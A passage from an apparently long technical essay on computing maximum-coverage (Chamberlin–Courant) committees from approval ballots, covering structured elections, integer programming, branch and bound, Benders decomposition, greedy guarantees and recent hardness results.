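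A matrix is totally unimodular if every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. The coordinates of each corner are then whole numbers divided by 1 or −1, so every corner is a real committee. A matrix of 0s and 1s is totally unimodular if its columns can be ordered so that the 1s in every row are consecutive. Ballots on a line give such rows. The condition on the number of seats adds a row of all 1s, which also fits the pattern, and the matrix remains totally unimodular when the voters' own variables are included.

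Fractions are unnecessary on a line. Let Y(c) be the total share of seats given to candidates 1 to c, so a voter who approves candidates a to b receives Y(b) − Y(a − 1). If some totals are not whole numbers, we can take all those with the same fractional part, say 0.4, and move them up or down together by a small amount. The difference between a total in this group and one outside it is never a whole number, so it cannot be 0 or 1, the only values at which a constraint starts to bind or a voter becomes fully covered. Coverage therefore changes at a steady rate, and moving in one of the two directions cannot reduce it. We keep moving that way until the group's fractional part matches another group's, then move the merged group. Eventually only whole numbers are left.

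Standard solvers for integer programs begin by solving the linear program. If the candidates fit a line, the solver can stop there, and it doesn't need the line as input. Otherwise it continues and still finds the right answer, though it may take much longer.

The property is sufficient for whole-number answers but not necessary. When the voters are on a line, the program can contain a block with determinant −2, so it may lack the property. *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* (Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proves that, for every Thiele rule, at least one best solution consists of whole numbers. Manurangsi and Sornat solved the same open problem independently.

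### How well real ballots fit a line

In *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024), Delemazure, Dong and colleagues looked for the order of candidates that best fitted approval ballots from surveys at the French presidential elections of 2017 (20,076 voters) and 2022 (1,379 voters). In the best order, the approved candidates were all next to each other on over 60 per cent of the ballots. For rankings from Irish elections, the best order fitted between 0.4 and 2.9 per cent of voters.

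The test for rankings is much stricter, because every top group must be unbroken, not just one. The French figure also makes the fit look better than it is, since a ballot with a single name fits any line. Betzler and colleagues repeat a claim by the economist Nicolaus Tideman that most of 87 real ranked elections in his collection were single-peaked, which is hard to reconcile with the Irish figures.

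The recurrence gives the exact answer only if every ballot fits the line, so it doesn't solve the French elections. It isn't needed there, because the 11 candidates in 2017 form at most 462 committees of any given size, few enough to check them all. A line would save far more time in an election with hundreds of candidates, but each extra candidate could create a gap in somebody's ballot.

The recurrence still works when a few candidates or ballots don't fit. Sornat and colleagues consider elections in which d candidates don't fit, such as new politicians whom voters can't yet place. For each of the 2^d subsets of these candidates, the program gives seats to the candidates in the subset, removes the voters they cover, and uses the recurrence to fill the remaining seats from the candidates who fit. Five such candidates require 32 runs. If a few ballots don't fit, the table can have a separate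 entry for each set of these ballots that the committee covers, so ten different odd ballots multiply the work by at most 1,024.

When there are more exceptions, we can ignore the ballots that don't fit and solve the rest exactly. The resulting committee's coverage is below the maximum by at most the number of voters ignored. This guarantee is useful if 1 per cent of the ballots are ignored, but poor if 40 per cent are.

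### Short ballots

The exact problem is NP-hard even if every voter names only two candidates. Skowron and Faliszewski prove that, for any fixed limit of two or more names per ballot, it is W[1]-complete with the number of seats as the parameter, so a fixed-parameter algorithm is unlikely. But they also prove that short ballots allow an approximation scheme. For any fraction below 1, such as 0.99, some algorithm guarantees that fraction of the maximum coverage in fixed-parameter time.

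One way to obtain such a guarantee is to search only among the most popular candidates. Suppose that nobody approves more than f candidates and that we accept losing a share ε of the greatest coverage. It is enough to shortlist the

L = k + k(f − 1)/ε

candidates with the most approvals and try every committee among them.

To see why, take a best committee, which covers M voters, and remove the members who are not on the shortlist. Fill their seats one at a time from the shortlist, always choosing the candidate who shares the fewest supporters with the members already seated. The seated members cover at most M voters, and each of these voters approves at most f − 1 other candidates. Together they give at most (f − 1) × M approvals to the shortlisted candidates not yet seated, of whom there are more than L − k. The chosen candidate therefore shares at most (f − 1) × M/(L − k) supporters with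 the seated members, which is εM/k. This candidate is also at least as popular as the member being replaced, so each replacement loses at most εM/k voters. There are at most k replacements, so the total loss is at most εM.

With a limit of three names, five seats and a permitted loss of 5 per cent, the shortlist has 205 candidates, however many people stand. They form about 2.9 billion committees, which one core can check for 10,000 voters in under eight minutes. An exhaustive search among 1,000 candidates would take 15 days. The number of seats limits the method much more than the number of candidates does. For ten seats and the same loss, the shortlist has 410 candidates and more than 10^19 committees.

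Skowron and Faliszewski prove a similar result for the number of voters left uncovered, using a randomized algorithm whose probability of failure can be made as small as desired. This guarantee is stronger when nearly every voter can have a representative.

Organisers can guarantee short ballots by limiting the number of names, as Polish parliamentary elections do, but they can't ensure that voters' opinions can be arranged along a line.

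### Candidates with few supporters

If no candidate has more than two supporters, we can find an optimal committee in polynomial time. We draw the voters as points and each candidate with two supporters as an edge between them. A matching is a set of edges that share no points, and a well-known algorithm finds the largest one in polynomial time. If it has q edges, the first q seats go to its candidates, and each covers two new voters. Every later seat can add only one more voter, until everyone who approves anybody is covered. Lassota and Sornat solved this case for every Thiele rule. With three supporters for each candidate, the problem is NP-hard even if every voter approves exactly two candidates.

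Fixed-parameter algorithms also exist for a small total coverage. Suppose we want to know whether k candidates can cover T voters, where T is small but there are thousands of voters. A table with an entry for every set of voters would be far too big, so we give each voter one of T colours at random and run the dynamic program from the start of this section on colours instead of voters. If the supporters of k candidates have all T colours among them, those candidates cover at least T voters. Conversely, if some committee covers T voters, those voters all get different colours with probability T!/T^T, and then the program finds a suitable committee.

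For T = 10 the chance is about 1 in 2,800. If a committee exists, 13,000 random colourings will find one with a probability of over 99 per cent. With 1,000 candidates this takes about 13 billion steps, or 13 seconds. For T = 20 the chance falls to 1 in 43 million, and reaching the same probability would take one core more than six years. Lassota and Sornat colour approvals instead of voters, which extends the idea to all Thiele rules. The algorithm in *Representative Families* (2014) is faster than earlier ones for covering a given number of elements. It goes through the candidates in turn and keeps only enough partial solutions to ensure that at least one can be extended to a full solution, if one exists. These methods are of little use for electing a representative committee, because they are fast only when the committee has to represent very few voters, such as ten out of thousands.

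In August 2026 a faster algorithm appeared for the question whether a committee of a given size can cover everyone, when no candidate has more than s supporters. Alman, Li and Pratt (2026), in *An algorithm for k-set cover*, where k stands for s, start from the dynamic program's 2^n steps and reduce the exponent to about

(1 − 1/s + 1.18/s^(3/2)) × n.

Small sets help because a committee that covers everyone must then have many members, which can be split into two halves in many ways. The algorithm draws a random sample of the voters and guesses which of them each half covers. A guess only has to match one of the possible splits, so it succeeds reasonably often. After a successful guess, the algorithm needs a table only for the voters outside the sample.

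The best earlier exponent, (1 − 0.929/s) × n, follows from work by Andreas Björklund in 2010. With the constant 1.18 from the proof, the new exponent is smaller only if s is at least 277. An election with s that large has at least 277 voters, so the new algorithm would need more than 2^275 steps to solve it.

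## Exact answers for larger committees: integer programming and branch and bound

Many elections lack convenient structure and are too large for exhaustive search. With 100 candidates, ten seats and 10,000 voters, trying every committee would take one core about a month. *Benders Decomposition for Very Large Scale Partial Set Covering and Maximal Covering* (Cordeau, Furini and Ljubić, 2018) reports solving 20 covering problems of this size in an average of 11 seconds each, using one core and the commercial solver CPLEX. The solver also proved that no better choice existed.

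Branch and bound can find an exact answer without checking every committee. It can discard a whole group of committees at once if none of them can cover more voters than a committee it has already found.

### Branch and bound

To discard a group, the search needs an upper bound on the coverage that any committee in the group can reach. The simplest bound uses each candidate's gain, the number of new voters they would cover by joining the members chosen so far. Gains never rise as the committee grows, because voters covered by a new member no longer count toward anyone else's gain. If r seats remain, the final coverage is therefore at most the coverage so far plus the r largest gains still available.

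Branch and bound uses such bounds as follows:

1. Find a good committee quickly, for example with the greedy method, and record its coverage as the best so far.
2. Split the possible committees into two groups, those that contain a certain candidate and those that don't.
3. Compute an upper bound for each group. If it is no higher than the best so far, discard the group.
4. Split each remaining group by another candidate and return to step 3. When a group has shrunk to one committee, compute its coverage and update the best so far if it is higher.
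5. When no groups remain, the best committee found is a winner.

In the election with ten voters and two seats, suppose the search has found that B and C cover ten voters. D has three supporters, and no other candidate has more than A's six. A committee that contains D therefore covers at most 3 + 6 = 9 voters, so the search drops all three such committees without computing their coverage. For A, the same calculation gives 6 + 5 = 11, which is too high to rule anything out. But once A has a seat, B, C and D would each add only two voters, so a committee with A covers at most eight. That leaves only B and C. (Since there are only ten voters, the search could have stopped as soon as it found this committee. In most elections no committee covers everyone.)

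The bound for D used an out-of-date gain for A, which adds only five voters once D has a seat. Using out-of-date gains saves work and is safe because they are never too low. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound for Submodular Function Maximization under Knapsack Constraint* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that recomputes a gain only if the old value is above the average gain per remaining seat needed to match the best committee found so far.

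Their solver handles any problem with diminishing gains in which each candidate has a cost and the committee must stay within a budget. If all the costs are equal, the budget is a number of seats. The solver's main innovation is a tighter bound. Suppose any set X of candidates joins the best committee as extra members. This cannot lower the committee's coverage, and the enlarged committee covers at most the voters that X covers plus the k largest gains from adding single candidates to X. If X is empty, this is the simple bound, which is 6 + 5 = 11 for the example. If X contains only A, the bound is 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, which proves before any splitting that no committee beats B and C. The solver tries each set that the greedy method builds along the way and keeps the lowest bound. With equal costs, this bound is never more than about 1.58 times the greatest coverage.

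### The integer program

General-purpose solvers get their bounds from the same integer program that Peters used for candidates on a line. Write x_c for the variable of candidate c, y_v for that of voter v, and A(v) for the set of candidates whom v approves. The program then maximises the sum of all the y_v, subject to these conditions:

- the x_c add up to k;
- y_v ≤ the sum of x_c over the candidates c in A(v), for every voter v;
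- 0 ≤ y_v ≤ 1 for every voter v;
- x_c is 0 or 1 for every candidate c.

Voter 1 in the example approves B and D, so her condition is y₁ ≤ x_B + x_D, which lets her count as covered only if B or D has a seat. The voters' variables don't need to be restricted to whole numbers. Once every x_c is 0 or 1, each voter's sum is either 0 or at least 1, so maximising coverage sets each y_v to exactly 0 or 1. The solver therefore has only m yes-or-no variables, however many people vote.

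The linear program that allows fractions of seats is called the linear relaxation. Its best value is an upper bound on the greatest coverage, because every real committee still satisfies the conditions and has the same coverage as before. Allowing fractions therefore cannot lower the maximum.

The election built from two separate triangles, with six candidates and three seats, shows how a solver combines the relaxation with branching. The relaxation's first bound is 6, while the best committee covers five voters. The solver splits the committees into those that include a chosen candidate and those that don't. In both groups the relaxation's maximum falls to 5.5. Coverage is a whole number, so neither group contains a committee that covers six. Solving three linear programs therefore proves that five is the maximum, without trying all 20 possible committees.

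The solver often needs little or no splitting. Cordeau and colleagues report that in earlier experiments by Snyder, with up to 800 customers and 800 sites, the relaxation already had a whole-number solution in more than 95 per cent of cases. In their own problems with 50,000 customers, the relaxation's value was on average about half a per cent above the true maximum.

### One variable instead of a million

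The integer program has a variable and a condition for every voter, so even its relaxation is slow to solve in a large election. With 50,000 voters, CPLEX needed between 100 and 190 seconds on average to solve the relaxation alone. Cordeau and colleagues avoid this with Benders decomposition, which Jacques Benders published in 1962. They replace all the voters' variables with one variable θ, which stands for the coverage, and bound it with conditions called cuts.

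To make a cut, choose any set F of voters and count them all as covered. Then, for each member of the committee, add the number of that member's supporters outside F:

θ ≤ |F| + the sum over all candidates c of x_c × (supporters of c outside F).

No committee covers more than this, since every voter it covers is either in F or among some member's supporters outside F.

The solver starts with a few cuts and finds the committee for which they allow the highest θ. It then computes that committee's real coverage. If this is lower than θ, the solver adds the cut in which F contains exactly the voters the committee covers. No one outside F approves any of the committee's members, so the new cut limits θ for that committee to its real coverage, and the solver can't overestimate it again.

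In the example, the cut with an empty F is θ ≤ 6x_A + 5x_B + 5x_C + 3x_D. It allows θ to reach 11 for A with either B or C. If the solver tries A and B, they cover eight voters, leaving only voters 9 and 10, so the next cut is θ ≤ 8 + 2x_C + x_D. If it then tries A and C, the cut is θ ≤ 8 + 2x_B + x_D. The table gives the highest θ for each committee after each cut is added.

| Committee | Real coverage | Cut with empty F | With the cut from A and B | With the cut from A and C |
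|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| A and C | 8 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| A and D | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B and C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B and D | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C and D | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

B and C now have the highest limit, and they do cover ten voters, so they win. Instead of writing out such a table, a real solver finds the highest θ by branch and bound on a program with only m + 1 variables. It also makes cuts from fractional solutions, by putting into F every voter whose approved candidates together hold at least one seat. Each cut takes a single pass through the ballots.

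### Measured running times

Cordeau and colleagues placed 100 possible sites and thousands of customers at random in a square. A site covers every customer within a fixed distance, and the task is to choose 10, 15 or 20 sites. The next table compares their average times, with a limit of 600 seconds, with the estimated time of an exhaustive search. Their customers have weights from 1 to 100, which would slow an exhaustive search further, because it would have to add up weights instead of just counting bits.

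| Voters | Seats | Exhaustive search | CPLEX on the full program | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 31 days | 11 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 10,000 | 20 | 2.7 million years | 5 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 months | 482 seconds (solved 5 of 20) | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 20 | 27 million years | 356 seconds (solved 13 of 25) | 38 seconds |

The decomposition solved all 210 problems with up to 100,000 customers. It also solved all 70 with a million customers, in 99 seconds on average, but only 26 of 70 with ten million and none with 20 million. *An Exact Algorithm for the Max-Min Covering Location Blocker Problem* (2026) uses the decomposition as part of its method for a harder problem, in which someone blocks some of the sites before the planner chooses among the rest.

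The number of candidates matters more than the number of voters. Gaar and Sinnl (2026), in *A note on the maximal covering location problem with customer preference ordering*, studied a company that opens new sites in a market where competitors already own a tenth of the locations. Each site has a cost and the company has a budget. They ran CPLEX on ten problems of each size, using one core for at most 300 seconds.

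| Locations | Customers | Most sites the budget allows | Solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 6 | 10 of 10 | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds |
| 100 | 900 | 13 | 10 of 10 | 1 to 12 seconds |
| 150 | 1,300 | 20 | 10 of 10 | 20 to 225 seconds |
| 200 | 1,800 | 27 | 2 of 10 | 220 and 280 seconds |

In the eight problems that CPLEX didn't finish, its upper bound was between 0.3 and 2.1 per cent above the best choice it had found. An organisation that had to stop the search at a deadline would at least know how much coverage it might be missing.

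Gaar and Sinnl also found that solving time depends heavily on how the problem is written. Earlier researchers used a variable for each customer-site pair to record which site each customer prefers. Gaar and Sinnl instead remove from each customer's list every site she likes less than a competitor's, which leaves an ordinary maximum coverage problem. This was about 22 times faster on the problems that both versions solved.

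Specialised branch-and-bound programs can handle some much larger problems. Hao and colleagues tested theirs on networks, where the task is to choose 20 vertices that together dominate as many vertices as possible. On a network of 2,529 vertices, which has more than 10^49 possible choices, their program took 1.4 seconds. *SubModST*, a solver that Woydt, Komusiewicz and Sommer published in 2024, did not finish the same problem in half an hour. But on a network of 17,903 vertices, *SubModST* took 250 seconds and the newer program took 1,161. Which program is faster depends on the data, so it makes sense to try more than one.

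*An Exact Solver for Submodular Knapsack Problems* (2025) combines its own branch and bound with a bound from a linear relaxation. Its solver consistently outperformed two earlier ones by Sakaue and Ishihata.

For elections, the most convenient tool is *abcvoting*, a free Python package. Lackner, Regner and Krenn (2023) describe its algorithms for many approval rules. For the approval Chamberlin–Courant rule, it offers several integer-programming solvers, a constraint-programming solver, branch and bound, and exhaustive search. By default it uses the first one available from a list in rough order of speed. The user enters the ballots as sets of candidates and calls one function with the number of seats. Dominik Peters's web application requires no programming.

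*Achieving Fully Proportional Representation is Easy in Practice* (2013) tested the free solver GLPK on rules for ranked ballots, using a laptop with a 1.46 GHz processor. The running time grew exponentially with the number of voters, and the paper concluded that the integer program was of very limited practical use. *Map of Elections* (2024) used integer programming to compute Chamberlin–Courant winners for many kinds of ranked elections, and the slowest computation took two minutes. The two papers used different elections, solvers and computers, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the improvement.

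### Elections that remain slow

A general solver can still fail on problems with a few hundred candidates and dozens of seats, as the 200-location problems show. The decomposition doesn't help when there are about as many candidates as voters, because removing the voters' variables then only halves the program. Cordeau and colleagues tried it on published problems with up to about 8,000 of each, and it failed to find the optimum within ten minutes. The networks that Hao and colleagues solved are similar in size, but in many networks a few vertices have far more neighbours than the rest. The largest gains then shrink quickly as the seats fill, so the bounds become effective early.

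Bounds rule out few committees when the candidates are all about equally good. Suppose 1,000 voters fill five seats from 50 candidates, and each voter approves each candidate with probability one half. The relaxation can give every candidate a tenth of a seat. A typical voter then has 2.5 seats' worth of representatives, so practically everyone counts as covered and the bound is 1,000. A random committee covers about 969 voters, and the best one covers around 990. The bound stays near 1,000 until only one or two seats are left to fill, so the solver must work through a large part of the two million committees. It also does much more work on each than an exhaustive search, which checks them all in about 0.03 seconds.

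In larger set cover problems too, a good answer can come quickly without a proof that it is the best one. In *An Exact Algorithm for Unicost Set Covering*, Demirović, Le Calvar and colleagues ran CPLEX for ten minutes on each of 45 standard problems in which every set has the same cost. It proved optimality for none of them, though on average it found its best solution after 30 seconds. A fast heuristic found a smaller cover in 31 cases.

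### Code and proof

Exhaustive search is the simplest to program. An integer program is also short to write, but it relies on a very large solver, and the strongest solvers are commercial. The decomposition requires the most programming, though Cordeau, Furini and Ljubić (2019) released their code with the published version of their article.

A solver's settings can also affect who wins. By default, the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi stop once the gap between the upper bound and the best solution is below 0.01 per cent. With fewer than 10,000 voters, this gap is less than one voter, so the answer is exact. With a million voters, another committee might cover up to 100 more voters. Election organisers should therefore set the permitted gap to zero. Solvers also calculate with rounded decimals, so it is sensible to recount the winning committee's coverage directly from the ballots. Lackner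 and colleagues note that having several algorithms for the same rule helps to test their correctness.

In return, a solver's bound can provide evidence that is easy to check. Someone who doubts the result of an exhaustive search has to repeat it. If the relaxation's value equals the coverage of the winning committee, one number between 0 and 1 for each voter is enough. Give voter v the weight w_v, and let each candidate's score be the total weight of their supporters. Then every committee's coverage is at most

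the sum of all the (1 − w_v) + the k highest scores.

This holds because a covered voter contributes 1 − w_v to the first sum and at least w_v to the members' scores. In the example, A's six supporters get weight 0 and the other four voters get weight 1. B, C and D then score 2 each, and the limit is 6 + 2 + 2 = 10. The theory of linear programming guarantees that the best weights give exactly the relaxation's value. If the solver had to split the committees into groups, the proof needs a list of weights for each group the solver discarded, so the proof can be very long.

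Exhaustive search finds every tied committee in one pass, while a solver normally stops at one winner. To look for a tie, we can add a condition that excludes the committee already found and solve the program again. For B and C the condition is x_B + x_C ≤ 1, and the best remaining committee covers eight voters, so there is no tie. To find all ties, branch and bound must discard only groups whose bound is lower than the best coverage so far. The abcvoting package returns all winning committees unless the user asks for just one.

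## The greedy method: what it guarantees and where it elects a different committee

The greedy method is the usual alternative when an exact search would take too long or when an organisation wants a count that its members can follow. It fills the seats one at a time, each time choosing the candidate who covers the most voters not yet covered. In the election with ten voters and two seats, A takes the first seat with six supporters. That leaves voters 1, 2, 9 and 10 uncovered, and B, C and D would each cover two of them. Whoever takes the second seat, the committee covers eight voters, while B and C together would cover all ten.

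With 100 candidates, ten seats and 10,000 voters, the greedy method tries at most 100 candidates for each seat. This takes about 157,000 operations on rows of bits, which one core does in less than 0.2 milliseconds. An exhaustive search of the same election takes a month.

### Diminishing returns and the guarantee

Greedy never falls below a known share of the greatest coverage, because coverage has diminishing returns. Write f(S) for the coverage of a set S of candidates. If S is part of a larger set T, then for every candidate c

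f(S ∪ {c}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {c}) − f(T).

Mathematicians call this property submodularity. The left side counts c's supporters who approve nobody in S, and the right side counts those who approve nobody in T. Anyone who approves nobody in T also approves nobody in S, so the left side can't be smaller. In the example, B adds five voters to an empty committee but only two once A has a seat.

Let M be the greatest coverage of any committee of k, and let G be the coverage of the greedy committee at some stage. Adding all k members of a best committee would raise the coverage to at least M. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least M − G, so at least one of them would add (M − G)/k voters or more. Greedy picks the candidate with the largest gain, so it closes at least a fraction 1/k of the gap between G and M. The gap starts at M and shrinks by a factor of at least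 1 − 1/k with each seat, so after k seats

greedy coverage ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) × M.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in 1978 for every submodular function that never decreases as the set grows. For two seats, the guaranteed share is three quarters. In the example, that means at least 7.5 of ten voters, so at least eight, which is the number the greedy method covers.

Greedy can be improved with little computation by running it once from every possible first member and keeping the best result. In the example, the run that starts with B continues with C and covers everyone. One of the runs starts with the most popular member of a best committee, who covers at least M/k voters. By the same argument with the remaining k − 1 seats, this run misses at most (1 − 1/k) × (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(k − 1) × M voters.

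| Seats | Share that greedy guarantees | Share if it starts from every candidate in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.747 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.688 |
| 20 | 0.642 | 0.660 |
| Limit for many seats | 0.632 | 0.632 |

The limit is 1 − 1/e. Fixing more members in advance raises the guarantee, but each one increases the number of runs. Trying every possible group of k − 1 fixed members amounts to exhaustive search.

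Nobody can improve the middle column by a cleverer analysis, because some elections come as close to it as we like. Here 401 voters fill two seats:

| Candidates approved | Voters |
|---|---|
| P and R | 100 |
| P | 100 |
| Q and R | 100 |
| Q | 100 |
| R | 1 |

R has 201 supporters, and P and Q have 200 each. Greedy elects R and then either P or Q, who adds 100 voters, for a total of 301. P and Q together cover 400. A similar election with three seats has three candidates who share 81 voters equally, and three decoys who each draw a third of the remaining voters from every camp. The decoys add 27, 18 and 12 voters, or 57 in all, which is 0.704 of 81. (Greedy ties at every step here, and a few extra voters for the decoys settle the ties the wrong way.)

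The election with P, Q and R also shows how sensitive the greedy method can be to a single ballot. If the last voter had approved P instead of R, greedy would have elected P and Q and covered all 401 voters. The vote for R changes one member of the committee and leaves a hundred voters without a representative. The exact rule elects P and Q either way.

### Feige's limit

In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of the best possible coverage that exceeds 1 − 1/e by any fixed margin. His proof converts each instance of an NP-hard problem into an election. If the instance has a solution, some committee of k members covers every voter; otherwise, no such committee covers more than slightly over 63.2 per cent. When there is no solution, the members' supporters overlap about as much as if each member had drawn a random 1/k of the electorate.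 A given voter would then be missed by all k members with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, the same expression as in the greedy guarantee.

The theorem doesn't apply when the number of seats is fixed. For five seats, exhaustive search finds the exact maximum in polynomial time, and even the greedy method guarantees 67.2 per cent of that maximum. The elections in Feige's proof must therefore have more and more seats as the puzzles grow.

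It doesn't apply to short ballots either if we allow fixed-parameter time, because the shortlist of popular candidates described earlier comes within any chosen share of the maximum. In *Parameterized Approximation of Max k-Weight CSP*, Kar, Saha and Sahu (2026) determined exactly which goals of this general kind allow such a scheme. They prove that, unless FPT = W[1], no such scheme exists when a voter counts as covered only if she approves at least two committee members, even if nobody names more than two candidates. Diminishing returns also fail here, since a voter's first representative adds nothing to the total and her second adds one.

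### Approximation for small committees

Feige's theorem leaves open whether a fixed-parameter algorithm could beat greedy when there are few seats and ballots can be long. Until October 2026 there was strong evidence that none could. Pasin Manurangsi proved in *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* (2019) that no algorithm beats greedy's share of 1 − 1/e by a fixed margin in time T(k) × N^(o(k)), where N is the size of the input and T is any function. Exhaustive search takes N^(O(k)), so beating greedy by a fixed margin seemed to take nearly as long as finding the exact answer. In January 2026 *FPT Approximations for Connected Maximum Coverage* still described the greedy share as tight even for fixed-parameter algorithms.

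Manurangsi's proof assumes Gap-ETH, the conjecture that even an approximate version of 3-SAT takes exponential time. In this version, an algorithm only has to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. A subexponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT also solves this easier problem, so the refutation of ETH also refuted Gap-ETH, and the proof no longer supports the lower bound. The bound may still be true, though, because the refutation doesn't provide a better approximation algorithm.

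Slightly weaker bounds hold for elections with many seats. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) considers the problem of covering every point with non-overlapping triples, where each point lies in at most three triples. If we read triples as candidates and points as voters, each candidate has three supporters and nobody approves more than three names. Under a conjecture that Brunner and colleagues prove equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm can distinguish, in 2^(r^0.99) steps, elections where some committee of r members covers everyone from elections where every committee of r misses at least a fixed share of the voters. This bound puts no useful limit on an election with five seats.

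For small committees, whether a fixed-parameter algorithm can beat greedy's 63.2 per cent by a fixed margin now depends on the Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis (PIH). Suppose we must pick one name from each of k slates, and rules for pairs of slates list which picks are compatible. PIH is the conjecture that no fixed-parameter algorithm can tell cases where some choice satisfies every rule from cases where every choice breaks at least a fixed share of the rules. Researchers already knew that if PIH holds, no fixed-parameter algorithm can beat greedy by a fixed margin.

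Karthik, Lee and Manurangsi (2024), in *On Equivalence of Parameterized Inapproximability of k-Median, k-Max-Coverage, and 2-CSP*, proved the converse by translating coverage into slates. They draw a random sample of voters and show that it preserves the gap between good and bad elections. For fixed k, the sample's size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They then split the sampled voters into a few groups. Some slates are used to choose the k members, and others to describe how those members cover each group. The rules require the two descriptions to agree.

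If PIH is true, no fixed-parameter algorithm can guarantee a larger share of the greatest coverage than the greedy method does. If it is false, randomized fixed-parameter algorithms can estimate the greatest coverage to within 1 per cent, or any other fixed margin. A fixed-parameter algorithm that guaranteed 70 per cent for every small committee would therefore imply that these closer estimates are possible.

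*Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis under ETH* (Guruswami, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proved PIH from ETH, which made the greedy limit look secure for three years. ETH is now known to be false, so that proof no longer supports the limit. Proving PIH from W[1] ≠ FPT alone would restore the limit, but Chen, Li and colleagues called this "a major open problem" in 2025, and no proof seems to have appeared since.

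A weak bound for maximum coverage does follow from W[1] ≠ FPT alone. Karthik and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a share of 1 − 1/ρ(k) is W[1]-hard for any computable function ρ(k) that grows without limit, however slowly. This rules out fixed-parameter algorithms whose losses shrink towards zero as committees grow, but not one that guarantees 99 per cent for every k.

### The set cover bounds of September 2026

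Set cover asks for the smallest committee that covers every voter. If k seats suffice, greedy needs at most about k × ln n seats, because every k further seats reduce the number of uncovered voters by a factor of at least e. Guruswami and Ren proved in *Almost Optimal FPT Inapproximability for k-SetCover* (September 2026) that no fixed-parameter algorithm comes within a factor of log m/log log m of the smallest committee unless W[1] = FPT. Earlier results under the same assumption had excluded only factors of (log m)^(o(1)).

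OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the proof in response to prompts from Guruswami and Ren, who checked it, wrote the paper and claim no intellectual credit. The core of the proof starts from the problem of finding k mutual neighbours in a graph. Each edge is a candidate, and the committee has k(k − 1)/2 seats, one for each edge that such a group would have. For a number h at least as large as the number of seats, each voter corresponds to a colouring of the vertices with 2h colours, together with a graph H drawn on the colours. H has at most h edges and no k colours that are all joined to one another. The voter approves an edge if its two ends have the same colour, or if H does not join their colours.

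If the graph has k mutual neighbours, the committee of all the edges between them covers everyone, because a voter who approved none of these edges would have k different colours all joined in her H, which is impossible. If the graph has no such group, even h seats are too few to cover everyone. Any h edges touch at most 2h vertices, and some voter's colouring gives all of these different colours. Replacing each vertex by its colour turns the h edges into a graph on the colours with no k that are all joined. One voter has this colouring and exactly this graph as her H, and she approves none of the h edges. The colourings come from a fairly small standard family, and the number of voters stays polynomial as long as h is at most about log m/log log m.

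Lin and Zheng (2026), in *Near-Logarithmic Inapproximability of Parameterized Set Cover*, found a similar proof independently and at almost the same time, as did Karthik. Lin and Zheng also describe a way to finish a greedy count. Once only a few voters are left uncovered, a program can cover them exactly, using a table with an entry for every set of these voters. If n/log m is much smaller than n, this brings the guaranteed number of seats well below k × ln n.

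These results are not quite strong enough to prove a limit for maximum coverage. Suppose some committee of k covers all n voters, and a fixed-parameter algorithm guarantees 64 per cent. We can run it repeatedly, each time on the voters still uncovered. Each round uses k more seats and leaves at most 36 per cent of those voters uncovered, so about 0.98 × ln n rounds cover everyone. To rule out the 64 per cent algorithm in this way, a set cover bound would have to be within about 2 per cent of ln n, but the September bounds are lower by a factor of log log m. *Parameterized Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Maximum k-Set Cover* (2013) shows more precisely that a fixed-parameter algorithm that beats 1 − 1/e by a fixed margin would yield a set cover approximation within a factor of (1 − η) × ln(n/ln n) for some fixed η above 0.

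### Greedy as a rule for elections

Faliszewski and colleagues regard the greedy method for set cover as "a voting rule in its own right". In *On the Parallelizability of Approval-Based Committee Rules*, Fitzsimmons, Hassan and Hemaspaandra (2025) also treat the version with a fixed number of seats as a voting rule. They call it sequential Chamberlin–Courant and break ties by the order of the candidates' names.

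The greedy method has several advantages as a voting rule. Officials can run it with paper ballots by counting the approvals, electing the leader, setting aside every ballot that names the winner and counting the rest again. Observers can follow each round. Adding a seat never removes a member already elected, whereas under the exact rule, adding a second seat in the ten-voter election replaces A with B and C. The greedy method also satisfies justified representation, a condition that protects large groups who agree on a candidate. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, describes this condition as a local version of maximising coverage.

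The objection to the greedy method is that it can fail to elect the committee with the greatest coverage. In the example, if ties go to the first name in the alphabet, A and B win, and voters 9 and 10 have nobody on the committee. If the society's statutes require the committee with the greatest coverage, this result is wrong, and C can prove it by showing that B and C would cover all ten voters, which takes a minute to check. C loses the seat only because of the method the officials used, and with six possible committees, computing time can't justify that.

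If the statutes prescribe the greedy method instead, the count is correct and C can only object to the rule. But the society can't tell voters 9 and 10 that their exclusion was unavoidable. Under the exact rule, A could object that the most popular candidate has no seat. That objection is about what a committee should be for, so the society can answer it by defending its aim, which is easier than defending a result that fails that aim.

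The complaint has less force when nobody can compute the exact winner. An organisation that searches until a deadline could start from the greedy committee and let anyone propose a better one, since comparing two committees takes one pass through the ballots. It could also publish an upper bound on coverage, like those used in branch and bound. In the ten-voter election, the greedy committee covers eight voters and the bound is ten, so the organisers would know that the committee is at most two voters short of the best possible.

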